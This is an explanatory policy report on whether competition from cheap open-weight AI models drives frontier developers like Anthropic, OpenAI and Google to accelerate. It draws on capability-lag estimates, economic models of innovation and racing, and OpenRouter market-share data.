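# Whether competition from open-weight models drives frontier AI developers to accelerate

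## What are open-weight models, and what are they said to do to the AI race?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numerical parameters learned in training, are available for anyone to download, run and modify. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer or the developer's partners, usually through an app or a programming interface. In late 2026 the most capable models are closed and come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Open-weight models are some months behind in capability, often at a fraction of the price, and most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

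People often make two claims about open-weight models in arguments over AI policy. The first is that these models push frontier developers to move faster. The second is that rules burdening only frontier developers will shift AI activity to others who answer to no one. Both claims depend on how companies price open models, why they give them away, and how far the models trail the frontier.

### Weights, hosting and price

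A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the output is useful, which takes enormous computing resources. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) distinguish the weights from a model's code and training data, and point out that many "open" releases contain little besides the weights. "Open-weight" is therefore a more accurate name than "open source", which in software means that outsiders can inspect and rebuild the whole program. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires.

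The weights matter most for competition because whoever has the file has the result of the training run without having paid for it. Small models run on a laptop or phone, but the largest need specialised hardware, so many customers use a third-party host, a company that loads the weights onto its own chips and sells access. One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. That is twice what OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

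Hosting is also what pulls the price down. Suppose that training a model costs F, that the model will sell Q million tokens before it is out of date, and that each million costs c to produce. A closed developer that wants its money back has to charge at least c + F/Q on average. A host that downloaded the weights never paid F and can stay in business at anything above c. If it charges much more than c, another host with the same file can undercut it. The company that trained the model may sell access too, but it has to compete with these hosts, so the price tends towards c, the cost of running the model. (Some licences restrict what users may do with the weights, which can blunt the effect.)

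Actual prices roughly fit this. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网科技, 2026), an article from the technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng, lists prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5. But these are different models, and the open one may simply be cheaper to run. Prices also sometimes rise. Mozilla records that in August 2026 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first list-price rise for an open model. So prices tend towards running cost, but only loosely. This tendency helps explain why open models, by Mozilla's estimate in July, accounted for about a third of AI usage but 4% of the revenue.

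Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a different way for a leader's spending to benefit a follower. The follower collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Developers could also sell permission to distill their models, and Hedlin (2026) suggests in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that closed laboratories license distillation to American open ones. A laboratory that relies heavily on distillation needs someone else to build a stronger model first, which complicates both claims.

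### Who gives models away, and why

The leading Chinese releases at the end of 2026 are Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the DeepSeek V4 family and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 family. France has Mistral Large 4. The American field has grown during the year and includes Meta's Muse Spark Open, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling 2 Small from the startup Thinking Machines Lab and, since 1 December, Amazon's Ergo.

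Some frontier developers also publish open-weight models. Google published the weights of Gemma 4 in April 2026. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5. The open model scored about nine points lower than GPT-5 on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Both companies keep their best models closed and publish the weights of weaker ones.

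A company can afford to give a model away if it earns its money from something else. Amazon rents out computing power, and it designed Ergo together with its own chip for running models (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*). Nvidia and AMD each put more than 200 new models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, many of them tuned to the company's own chips. Hugging Face's view is that such models serve partly to show off the hardware, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Customers also ask for open weights, and Amazon (2026) says they want to run a model on their own machines and adapt it with their own data. A free model can also attract developers, who have built more than 170,000 further models on Qwen, according to 凤凰网科技.

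Laboratories with nothing else to sell have a harder time. Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise capital because investors doubt that giving weights away can make money. This affects how long the competition can last, since low model prices could ruin a company that depends on model sales but do much less harm to a chip maker, which may even welcome them.

### How far behind the open models are

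The capability lag is the time an open-weight model takes to match what the best closed model could already do. The several estimates of this lag measure different things.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This rule is lenient, because the researchers re-estimated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When they required its central score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

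In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at release. The lag is smallest on release day and then grows by one day every day until the next strong open model appears. No better open model than Kimi had arrived by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI's average includes this waiting time, which is one reason it is longer than Kimi's 64 days.

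Mozilla measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of tasks they can complete. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops to 50%. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimates a lag of about 4.4 months. The task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla finds that the task length for open models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. The lag would shrink if both trends held, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified.

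The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking skills. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and in simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that might take a human expert 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. Its internal tests of open models from most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

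Later results on the same subject are less favorable to open models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber capability. The Decoder reported that when the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 together, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at developing exploits. An open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the leaders have just made a large jump. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model only 3.4 months older but scored nine index points below the best closed model of the day. Cloutier and colleagues think this is the normal pattern. In their account, a frontier developer opens each new era with a jump, others work out how it was done, and the gap closes until the next jump, with the catch-up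 time halving from era to era.

The choice of test affects the estimated lag between open and closed models at least as much as the arithmetic does. On DeepSWE, a public test of software engineering, Amazon reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 71.3% for Anthropic's closed Opus 5.5. On programming tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it keeps out of training data, Opus leads with 85.3% to Kimi's 58.6%. These results call for some caution because Amazon chose the tasks and Ergo comes first among the open models on them. But Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones. The public figures of two to six months therefore probably understate the lag for much real work.

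These estimates also understate how far open models are behind frontier developers' internal work. They are measured from a closed model's public release, and developers hold models back for safety or business reasons. On 1 September 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described tests of a model that OpenAI was still preparing for release and judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. If a developer has a capability three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the open model is seven months behind the developer's internal work. Outsiders do not know how long the delay before release usually is, but the developers, who decide how fast to go, do know.

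### The two claims

The acceleration claim: *competition from open-weight models makes frontier developers move faster than they would if those models did not exist.*

The leakage claim: *rules or costs that fall only on frontier developers shift AI use and development to people and firms who are less accountable.*

The usual argument that open-weight models speed up frontier developers starts from price. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear in the industry that if open models stay good enough at a fraction of the cost, AI models will become a commodity and frontier developers' margins will collapse. On this argument, a developer can keep charging a premium only while its models are better, so it hurries to improve them. Özcan and colleagues write of open and closed models "advancing in a tight loop". This fairly describes the order of releases in 2025, but open and closed models could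 keep pace without either speeding up the other.

In the study of regulation, leakage is the part of an activity that a rule reduces in one place but that reappears among people or firms the rule does not bind. One-sided burdens exist in AI. In August 2026 the White House had a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed frontier models for cyber risk, and it reportedly did not extend to open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hedlin makes a related argument that if the United States abandoned open models, Chinese ones would spread and the safety risks would get worse.

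The leakage claim conflates the movement of use with the movement of development. When a bank replaces a closed model with a downloaded one, its use moves but research does not. Development moves only if engineers, money or computing power go to models outside the rule. "Less accountable" also combines several things. A developer is accountable to the extent that others can identify it, hold it to enforceable duties and check its work, and that it can correct or withdraw a model. Open release rules out the last of these, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the developer and the country.

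### What "accelerate" can mean

People who say that open models accelerate the frontier may have any of five things in mind:

1. Frontier developers spend more on research, in money, staff or computing power.
2. Their best models, public or not, gain capability faster. Extra spending is meant to bring this about and may fail to.
3. They release finished models earlier. To customers this looks like faster progress, even if nothing in the laboratory has changed.
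4. They shorten safety testing. This is one way to release earlier, but a developer can also save the time elsewhere.
5. They cut prices. Use then spreads faster, while each sale leaves less to spend on research.

These five effects can work against each other. A price war might bring AI to more people but slow the growth of capability, because developers could no longer afford the next training run. A company might skip some safety testing to release a model early, yet leave its research schedule unchanged. Evidence for one effect is therefore weak evidence for the others. Price cuts are the easiest to observe, but they are weak evidence of what happens inside a laboratory.

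Both claims are about causes, so each needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If a frontier developer releases a new model three weeks after a strong open one, most of the work must have been under way already, because training and testing usually take much longer. The company may have brought the release forward, or it may have planned that date months before. It also has closed rivals, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would compete with one another even without open-weight models. The right comparison is therefore the same company with the same closed rivals and no open ones. No one can observe that directly, though a developer's earlier schedule, or its conduct in markets where open models are weak, may approximate it.

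The leakage claim has the same difficulty. If a new rule delays a closed model and the use of open models rises the next month, some of those new users were leaving the closed model anyway because of its price. Other users of the delayed model will have switched to a different closed model, and some of the work may not get done. Only development that the rule causes counts as leakage, so a Chinese laboratory's next model doesn't count if the laboratory would have trained it anyway. Leakage could even be negative, since a rule that slows the leaders may also slow followers that learn from the leaders' outputs.

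## Should a cheap rival make a leading developer speed up or slow down, in theory?

A cheap rival lowers both the profit a developer earns from its current model and the profit it can expect from a better one. The incentive to build the better model depends on the difference between these two profits, so a cheap rival can raise that incentive, lower it or leave it unchanged. Economists have studied this problem in other industries for decades, and several recent economic models examine it in AI.

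### If all customers are alike

The simplest model comes from *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* (jessicata, 2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post concludes that better open models either weaken a closed developer's incentive to race or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the best open model cost x to train, and a single closed developer has trained a model at a higher cost, y. Each customer gets a value per day of f(x) from the open model and f(y) from the closed one, where f depends only on training cost. The open model is free, so a customer will pay at most f(y) − f(x) per day for the closed one. With n identical customers over m days, the developer's revenue is nm(f(y) − f(x)), which falls whenever the open model improves.

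Now suppose the developer can upgrade to a model that costs z, which is more than y. The extra revenue is

nm(f(z) − f(x)) − nm(f(y) − f(x)) = nm(f(z) − f(y)).

A better open model never increases the developer's gain from upgrading, and it reduces the gain only once it overtakes the current closed model. Until then, the open model's value drops out of the equation. Suppose its value is 10, the current closed model's is 16 and the upgrade's is 20. The developer charges 6 now and would charge 10 after upgrading, a gain of 4. If the open model improves to 13, the two prices fall to 3 and 7, but the gain is still 4. If it improves to 18, the current closed model earns nothing and the upgrade earns 2, so the gain falls to 2. At 20, the gain is zero.

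An upgrade's value also depends on which open models the developer expects. Suppose the developer plans over 100 days and expects the open model to jump from 10 to 18 after day 40. The upgrade then brings in 40 × 4 + 60 × 2 = 280 per customer, instead of 100 × 4 = 400. So the announcement of a strong open model can make an upgrade less attractive even before the model is released.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a similar result for spending on safety. In its game, a provider sells a model to firms that build on it. An open-weight alternative gives those firms a better fallback, so the provider has to accept lower fees. Its investment in safety stays the same because, as in jessicata's example, the fallback costs the provider the same amount whether or not it invests.

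The result depends on three strong assumptions: there is only one closed developer, running a model costs nothing, and all customers value a given model equally. jessicata defends the first by arguing that models have different strengths, so each developer has a small monopoly in its own niche. That is doubtful for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which compete for many of the same customers.

Several readers of the post objected to its picture of the developer as a pure profit-maximiser. One said that founders tend to believe strongly that they will succeed, so they may take a long time to slow down training after learning that models are hard to make money from, and will hurry to stay ahead in the meantime. Another said that the maker of the best open model might prefer slow progress, yet release its next model early to protect its prestige when someone else publishes a better one.

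A third reader imagined a laboratory that would rather not advance the frontier and does so only as far as it must to stay ahead of open models. jessicata replied that this changes nothing if the laboratory's reluctance grows in proportion to its lead, because the reluctance then just scales down the revenue. But it does matter if the laboratory wants some minimum lead. If it wants to be at least 5 ahead, a laboratory at 16 can pause while the open model is at 10, but has to advance once the open model reaches 12. In this case a better open model does speed up research, and the objection is serious for jessicata's conclusion because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken or vain.

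### If customers differ

In jessicata's model every customer leaves at the same moment, when the open model becomes the better one. Real customers differ in what they need and how much they care about price, so they leave gradually. Economists often describe this with a logit formula. If the closed model has appeal *a* and the open model appeal *b*, the closed model's share is

share = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

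Appeal includes quality, price and convenience, so a low price can make up for an open model's somewhat lower quality. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses a version with many models to estimate which ones software developers adopt. The table shows what a closed developer gains by raising its model's appeal from 2 to 3.

| Appeal of the open model | Closed share before | Closed share after | Gain |
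|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 95% | 7 points |
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

The developer's gain from an upgrade is large when its model and the open model are about equally attractive, because many customers are then close to switching. The gain is small when the open model is weak, because the developer already has nearly every customer, and when the open model is very strong, because most customers stay out of reach even after the upgrade. A better open model can therefore triple the reward for an upgrade, which could never happen if customers were identical.

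However, a larger share is worth less if each sale earns less. Suppose the developer keeps 70% of its revenue as profit when the open model's appeal is 0. The upgrade then adds 7.2 points of share at a 70% margin, or about $5 of profit for every $100 in the market. When the open model's appeal is 2, the upgrade adds 23.1 points, so it adds more profit than in the first case as long as the margin stays above about 22%.

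That calculation holds revenue per customer fixed, but if the margin falls because the developer cuts its price, revenue falls too. A developer that charges $100 for something that costs $30 to provide can cut the price to about $52, leaving a 42% margin, before the incentive drops below its old level. The incentive is therefore still stronger after a price cut of nearly half, but not after one that takes the price close to running cost.

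*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) assumes that developers invest to win head-to-head comparisons. If the win rate is logistic, as in the table, a small improvement raises it most against a rival of equal strength. The paper also reports data from LM Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. This suggests that leaders have been moving from the first row of the table towards the second.

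Raman and colleagues also find that developers improve most where they are furthest behind. A developer that trails the best rival by 10 more points in a category improves by 4.8 more points there in its next release. But this is evidence about followers, since a leader has no gap to close, and Raman and colleagues do not claim that competition caused the pattern.

### The escape effect and the lost-profit effect

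The logit example combines two forces. The escape effect is the added incentive to improve a product when a rival is close behind, because staying put would lose customers. The lost-profit effect is the reduced incentive to improve it when rivals will soon compete away the profit from the improvement. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known treatment of the two effects, and it calls the second one "Schumpeterian" after the economist Joseph Schumpeter.

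In their model, two firms compete in each industry. Either they are level or one is a single step ahead. A level firm earns π₀, a leader earns π₁ and a follower earns nothing. A firm that does research at rate n pays n²/2 for it and moves up a step with probability n per unit of time. A follower also catches up at rate h without doing any research, by copying. Each level firm then chooses the research rate

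n₀ = √(h² + 2(π₁ − π₀)) − h.

A level firm does research to gain π₁ − π₀, the extra profit from getting ahead. Aghion and colleagues treat stronger competition as a lower π₀, because level firms collude less and so earn less, while a leader earns as much as before. With π₁ = 0.5 and h = 0.1, going from the weakest competition to the strongest raises a level firm's research rate from 0.61 to 0.90, which is the escape effect. The follower's rate falls from 0.46 to 0.35 through the lost-profit effect, because catching up now leads to a less profitable position.

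Together, these effects produce an inverted U, with innovation rising and then falling as competition increases. When competition is weak, firms are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation. When it is intense, one of two level firms soon pulls ahead, and the discouraged follower is slow to catch up. The leader does not innovate either, because the model assumes that if it moved ahead a step, its rival would automatically copy the step it had just left. More competition therefore slows innovation.

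To test this, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 firms listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how small profit margins were. Because innovation also affects margins, they used policy changes that shifted competition for reasons other than innovation: the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the British competition authority. They found the inverted U, with its peak near the median industry and a steeper curve where firms were technologically close. They found the same shape when they measured innovation by research spending, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

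Frontier developers resemble the level firms in this model, at least in relation to one another. An open-weight model could change each term in the formula:

- It lowers π₀ if customers will no longer pay much for a model that is merely as good as the others. This increases research.
- It lowers π₁ if even the best closed model has to be cheap to keep its customers. This reduces research.
- It raises h if followers can learn from the published model. With π₀ = 0, raising h from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts a level firm's research rate from 0.90 to 0.62.

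Copying can also speed up progress in this model, because it brings firms level again sooner and only level firms advance the frontier. Aghion and colleagues show that the peak of the inverted U is higher in industries with more copying. So even in this model, easier copying does not have a clear effect on the overall pace.

They also discuss a 1983 model by the economist Oliver Hart in which managers care more about keeping the firm alive than about profit. Competition makes these managers work harder, because otherwise the firm may fail. They resemble the reluctant laboratory in the replies to jessicata. An earlier version of the paper by Aghion and colleagues adds that firms under debt pressure may innovate more, especially where competition is weak.

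### Intel without AMD

The assumption that the leader never innovates fits frontier AI developers poorly. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) drops it and closely studies the market for personal computer processors. Intel and its smaller rival AMD sold about 95% of these processors, and benchmarks measured their quality directly, which makes the case unusually similar to AI.

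Goettler and Gordon built a model in which both firms choose prices and research spending every quarter, while consumers decide whether to buy now or wait for something better. They fitted it to data on prices, quality, costs and market shares from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry as if AMD had never existed. Without AMD, quality would have improved 4.2% faster, but prices would have been about 50% higher and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

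Without its rival, Intel would have spent $1.67 billion a quarter on research, twice the $830 million that the two firms spent together in the simulated duopoly. That extra spending produced only 4.2% more progress. A change in AI developers' spending may likewise be a poor guide to how fast their models improve.

In Goettler and Gordon's model, Intel innovates faster without AMD. Chips last for years, so Intel would then compete mainly with the chips its customers already own. It would have to offer something clearly better to make a sale, and it could charge more for it. When Goettler and Gordon instead assumed that firms set prices without thinking about later upgrades, the two firms innovated faster than one.

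The paper also found that competition speeds up innovation if many first-time buyers enter the market, or if customers care a lot about quality and little about price. The effect depends on how easily firms can copy each other. In simulations with two equally strong firms, innovation was below the monopoly rate when copying was at the level estimated from the data, but 11% above it when copying was at 40% of that level. With no copying, one firm eventually fell so far behind that it gave up, and the other then innovated less.

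AI differs from processors in ways that mostly favour the escape effect. Many customers pay for closed models by the token or by the month, so a developer has to win their business continually. The market is also attracting new users quickly. In a version of the model with goods that do not last, Goettler and Gordon found that leaders innovated faster as the two firms' products became closer substitutes. (Open weights do last, of course. A downloaded model works as well in three years as it does today, so closed developers compete with every open model published so far, much as Intel competed with its old chips.)

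Price competition, however, gives a leader reason to slow down. When Goettler and Gordon replaced AMD with a second Intel in their model, price competition intensified and the industry's innovation rate fell by 16%. An open model that matched the frontier and sold at running cost would put even more pressure on prices, because its hosts would only have to cover the cost of running it, while AMD also had to pay for its own research.

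### What open models do for followers

An open model competes with other developers' products, but publishing it also helps those developers. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, considers developers who promptly publish their code, algorithms and ideas, which is much more than releasing weights. He thinks that if a law or norm pushed everyone towards openness, developers would find it harder to profit from their ideas and might invest less, but they would also duplicate less of each other's work. He does not think there is a general answer to how this would affect speed overall. If a single developer chooses to be more open, the others' incentives change less, and he thinks this plausibly speeds up progress.

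Openness also makes developers more alike. Bostrom argues that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can work near the frontier. Open weights have only part of this effect, because a follower can start from the published model and skip the cost of the first training run, but it doesn't learn everything about how to train the next one.

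Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs to the companies that publish models. They argue that the companies accept this loss because outside developers adapt and build on the model, and the publisher uses what it learns to improve the next generation. If they are right, a leader can't expect losses to drive open models out of the market, and has to plan for an open rival that keeps improving, as in jessicata's example with the jump after day 40.

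A leader under pressure can also do something other than research. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, describe a developer that sells to a company building an application and knows that a competitor will arrive later. The developer has three strategies:

- "Harvest": charge a high fee, be fully open and accept that the customer will leave.
- "Defend": keep the high fee but share less, so that switching is harder.
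- "Dominate": charge a low fee, so that the customer uses the model heavily and builds up experience with it that would be costly to replace.

The choice depends on how strongly a customer's experience with one model ties the customer to it. All three responses involve price and openness, because Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also treats the general-purpose model's initial performance as given. Neither paper can show whether open models speed up research, but Xu and colleagues do show that a company can respond to a competitor by cutting prices or locking in customers, without improving its model any faster.

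### Races in which safety costs time

A race to build very powerful AI differs from a market because the winner may take nearly everything and the losers may care a great deal about who wins. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus s, builds the AI, so taking precautions lowers a team's score. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the teams' enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

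Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ, which would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is enmity. The second team therefore lets the leader win as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e, so the leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%.

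Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. With maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own.

Open weights could therefore raise the risk by shortening the leader's lead, bringing in more teams and showing everyone how capable the publisher is. As Bostrom explains, if making a finished system safe takes six more months, a leader whose rivals are three months behind has to choose between the safety work and its lead. It faces the same choice over precautions that make a system slower.

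But the model doesn't represent time. The teams decide how careful to be, and their capabilities are fixed from the start, so the model gives a reason to expect weaker safety work but not faster research. It also applies only if the followers could win. An open-weight model that always stays several months behind doesn't threaten a leader in this way, though a company that builds on it might.

Winning may also not be worth the risk. A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts argues that going fast in AI is not clearly good even from a selfish point of view. People may be racing anyway, just as chess champions might play aggressive chess at an event that only gives prizes for checkers. If so, a developer might speed up in response to an open rival even when slowing down would serve it better.

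### Why a state may respond differently

A company loses income when an open model becomes good enough to replace its own. A government that wants AI for military or economic power loses little, because it was not planning to sell its model, and open models still help it if it is behind. One reply to jessicata's post imagines a Chinese government that thinks it is too far behind to catch up, so it spends its money on other defences. Then someone publishes a strong open model, Chinese researchers learn from it and get close to the frontier, and a large AI programme starts to look worthwhile.

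A government may also care about the size of its lead in a way that companies do not. If it believes that the first country to get a certain distance ahead can win any later contest, it will see almost no value in a lead until it reaches that distance, and a great deal once it does. An open model that brings a rival country closer to that point, or cuts the government's own lead below it, could then lead to much higher spending. But a country that wanted AI mainly for its schools and offices might download the open model and drop its plans to build one. So the argument that open models make states race is strongest for the few that hope to lead.

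State money would also change how companies behave. A frontier developer with large government contracts depends less on the premium that open models take away, so the lost-profit effect would reduce its research less.

### When each answer holds

Most of these economic models compare building a better AI model with not building it, but the acceleration claim is also about timing. Suppose a closed model earns a premium of $1 billion a month until an open model matches it and nothing after that, and each new closed model costs $3 billion. If open models take six months to catch up, the developer does best to release a new model every six months, making a profit of $3 billion on each. Waiting longer would leave it without the premium for a while, and releasing sooner would replace a model that was still earning it.

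Now let the capability lag shrink to four months. The best plan is a new model every four months, with a profit of $1 billion on each. The developer's yearly spending on new models goes up from $6 billion to $9 billion, even though it earns less. If the lag shrinks to two months, each model brings in $2 billion and costs $3 billion, and the developer does best to stop. So in this example a shrinking lag first speeds up the frontier and then halts it. The turning point comes when the monthly premium multiplied by the lag no longer covers the cost of a new model. (The example leaves out closed rivals and assumes that haste costs nothing extra.)

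The conditions for each answer are then fairly specific. An open rival should make a leading developer speed up its research if:

- the open model takes many customers from the current closed model but would take far fewer from the next one;
- the developer can recover the cost of the next model before open models match it;
- customers will pay for quality, and new ones keep arriving;
- the developer was going more slowly than it could have, out of caution or comfort.

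A cheap rival should make the developer slow down if open models will soon match the upgrade too, if their low price limits what even the best model can charge, or if followers can copy each advance quickly and cheaply. A developer that funds research from its sales may also have to slow down because it has less money, however strong its incentive to get ahead. Which case applies can depend on the size of the market. In *Power Couple?*, a study of AI and energy, Gui and Dai (2026) find that competition between AI developers reduces their margins, but that in a large enough market the margins still support a push to the frontier.

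An open rival gives a leading developer no reason to speed up or slow down if it reduces profit on the current model and the next by the same amount. This happens in jessicata's example until the open model overtakes the closed one. The case requires nearly identical customers, so it is probably the least common in practice.

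## How fast do models lose customers to rivals, and how much of that is due to open weights?

Whether a cheap rival speeds up a leading developer depends partly on how long a new model earns money and who takes its customers. The most detailed public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from nearly every company. Customers can switch models by changing one line of code, and OpenRouter publishes how many tokens each model processes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses these figures to measure how quickly models lose their share of revenue.

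### Half the revenue share in twelve weeks

Zhang and colleagues compiled weekly figures from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's rankings and, for the latest 22 weeks, from its official data feed. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Each version is a fixed set of weights that does not wear out, so any loss of customers must have another cause. Zhang and colleagues estimated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price. They combined benchmark results from Artificial Analysis into a single capability score, measured in standard deviations.

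A version counts as "frontier" here if it is among the most capable 10% on sale when it launches. Losses are measured from four weeks after launch, because customers need time to adopt a new model. From that point, the median frontier version loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96% in a year. The speed depends on the use. A frontier version's share of tokens halves in nine weeks in programming and 29 weeks in role-play, but doesn't fall at all in translation.

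A model version can lose share without losing much revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter grew faster than OpenAI and Anthropic. If it had grown only as fast as they did, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

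Companies hold their market position much better than their individual models do. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. But its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took more than 80% of paid revenue in early 2025, lost three quarters of that share within four weeks after Anthropic released its next model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leaders, the developer's lead in capability shrinks by about 40% to 50% a year, far more slowly than a single model loses market share.

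### Who takes the customers

A model version can lose share because it becomes less attractive or because the alternatives become more attractive. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues assume that the appeal of versions stays constant if they are at least 26 weeks old and their prices have not changed. If these versions together lose 5% of their share in a week, the alternatives must have improved by a corresponding amount. The alternatives responsible are those that gained share that week.

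By this accounting, newer versions from other developers took 84% of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year, and newer versions from the same developer took 14%. In a sample of 277 applications, the makers of coding tools and other products also replaced older models with newer ones within their products, about as fast as OpenRouter's customers did overall.

The estimate that rivals account for about four fifths of the loss is less certain than the twelve-week half-life. It comes from only 28 versions, and its 95% interval runs from 63% to 112%. The share can exceed 100% because a version's own appeal may rise while it loses customers. If the comparison group contains only versions at least a year old, the rivals' share drops to 53%. If customers prefer to stay with the same company when they upgrade, the developer's own new models account for about a third of the loss.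 Comparable rivals arrive more than once every two weeks, so there are almost no quiet months to compare with the busy ones.

Price cuts on existing models explain almost none of the loss, because developers rarely change the price of a model after launch. New models offer more capability for the money, so the price of a given level of capability falls by about 71% a year. Customers may still switch because of price, but if a company leaves Claude for a new and much cheaper open model, the loss is attributed to the new rival, not to a price cut.

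Zhang and colleagues are also much less sure how strongly customers respond to price than how strongly they respond to capability. They tried to use DeepSeek's cheap releases of early 2025 as a natural experiment, but the same method gave a similar result for almost any eight-week period. Price is the main attraction of many open models, so this uncertainty seriously limits any estimate of how many customers those models take.

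### The obsolescence formula

The obsolescence rate is the speed at which an unchanged model loses its share of the market as better models appear. In the logit model of demand, it has a simple form:

obsolescence rate = sensitivity to capability × share held by others × frontier growth.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the sensitivity at 2.74, which means that an advantage of one standard deviation in capability multiplies a model's share relative to a rival's by about 15. The best available capability grows by 1.03 standard deviations a year. A typical frontier version has an average of 1.6% of the market in its first year, leaving 98.4% to others. The rate is therefore

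2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 ≈ 2.78 log points a year.

Log points measure proportional change, and the effects of separate pressures can be added together when expressed in them. A loss of x log points leaves a fraction e⁻ˣ of the original share, so a loss of 2.78 log points leaves about 6%, a 94% loss.

| Pressure on an unchanged model | Log points a year | Share lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All other products, from the formula | 2.78 | 94% |
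| All other products, from the accounting | 2.56 | 92% |
| "Open-weight option" alone | 0.53 | 41% |
| "Open-weight option" after a further narrowing of the gap | 1.09 | 66% |

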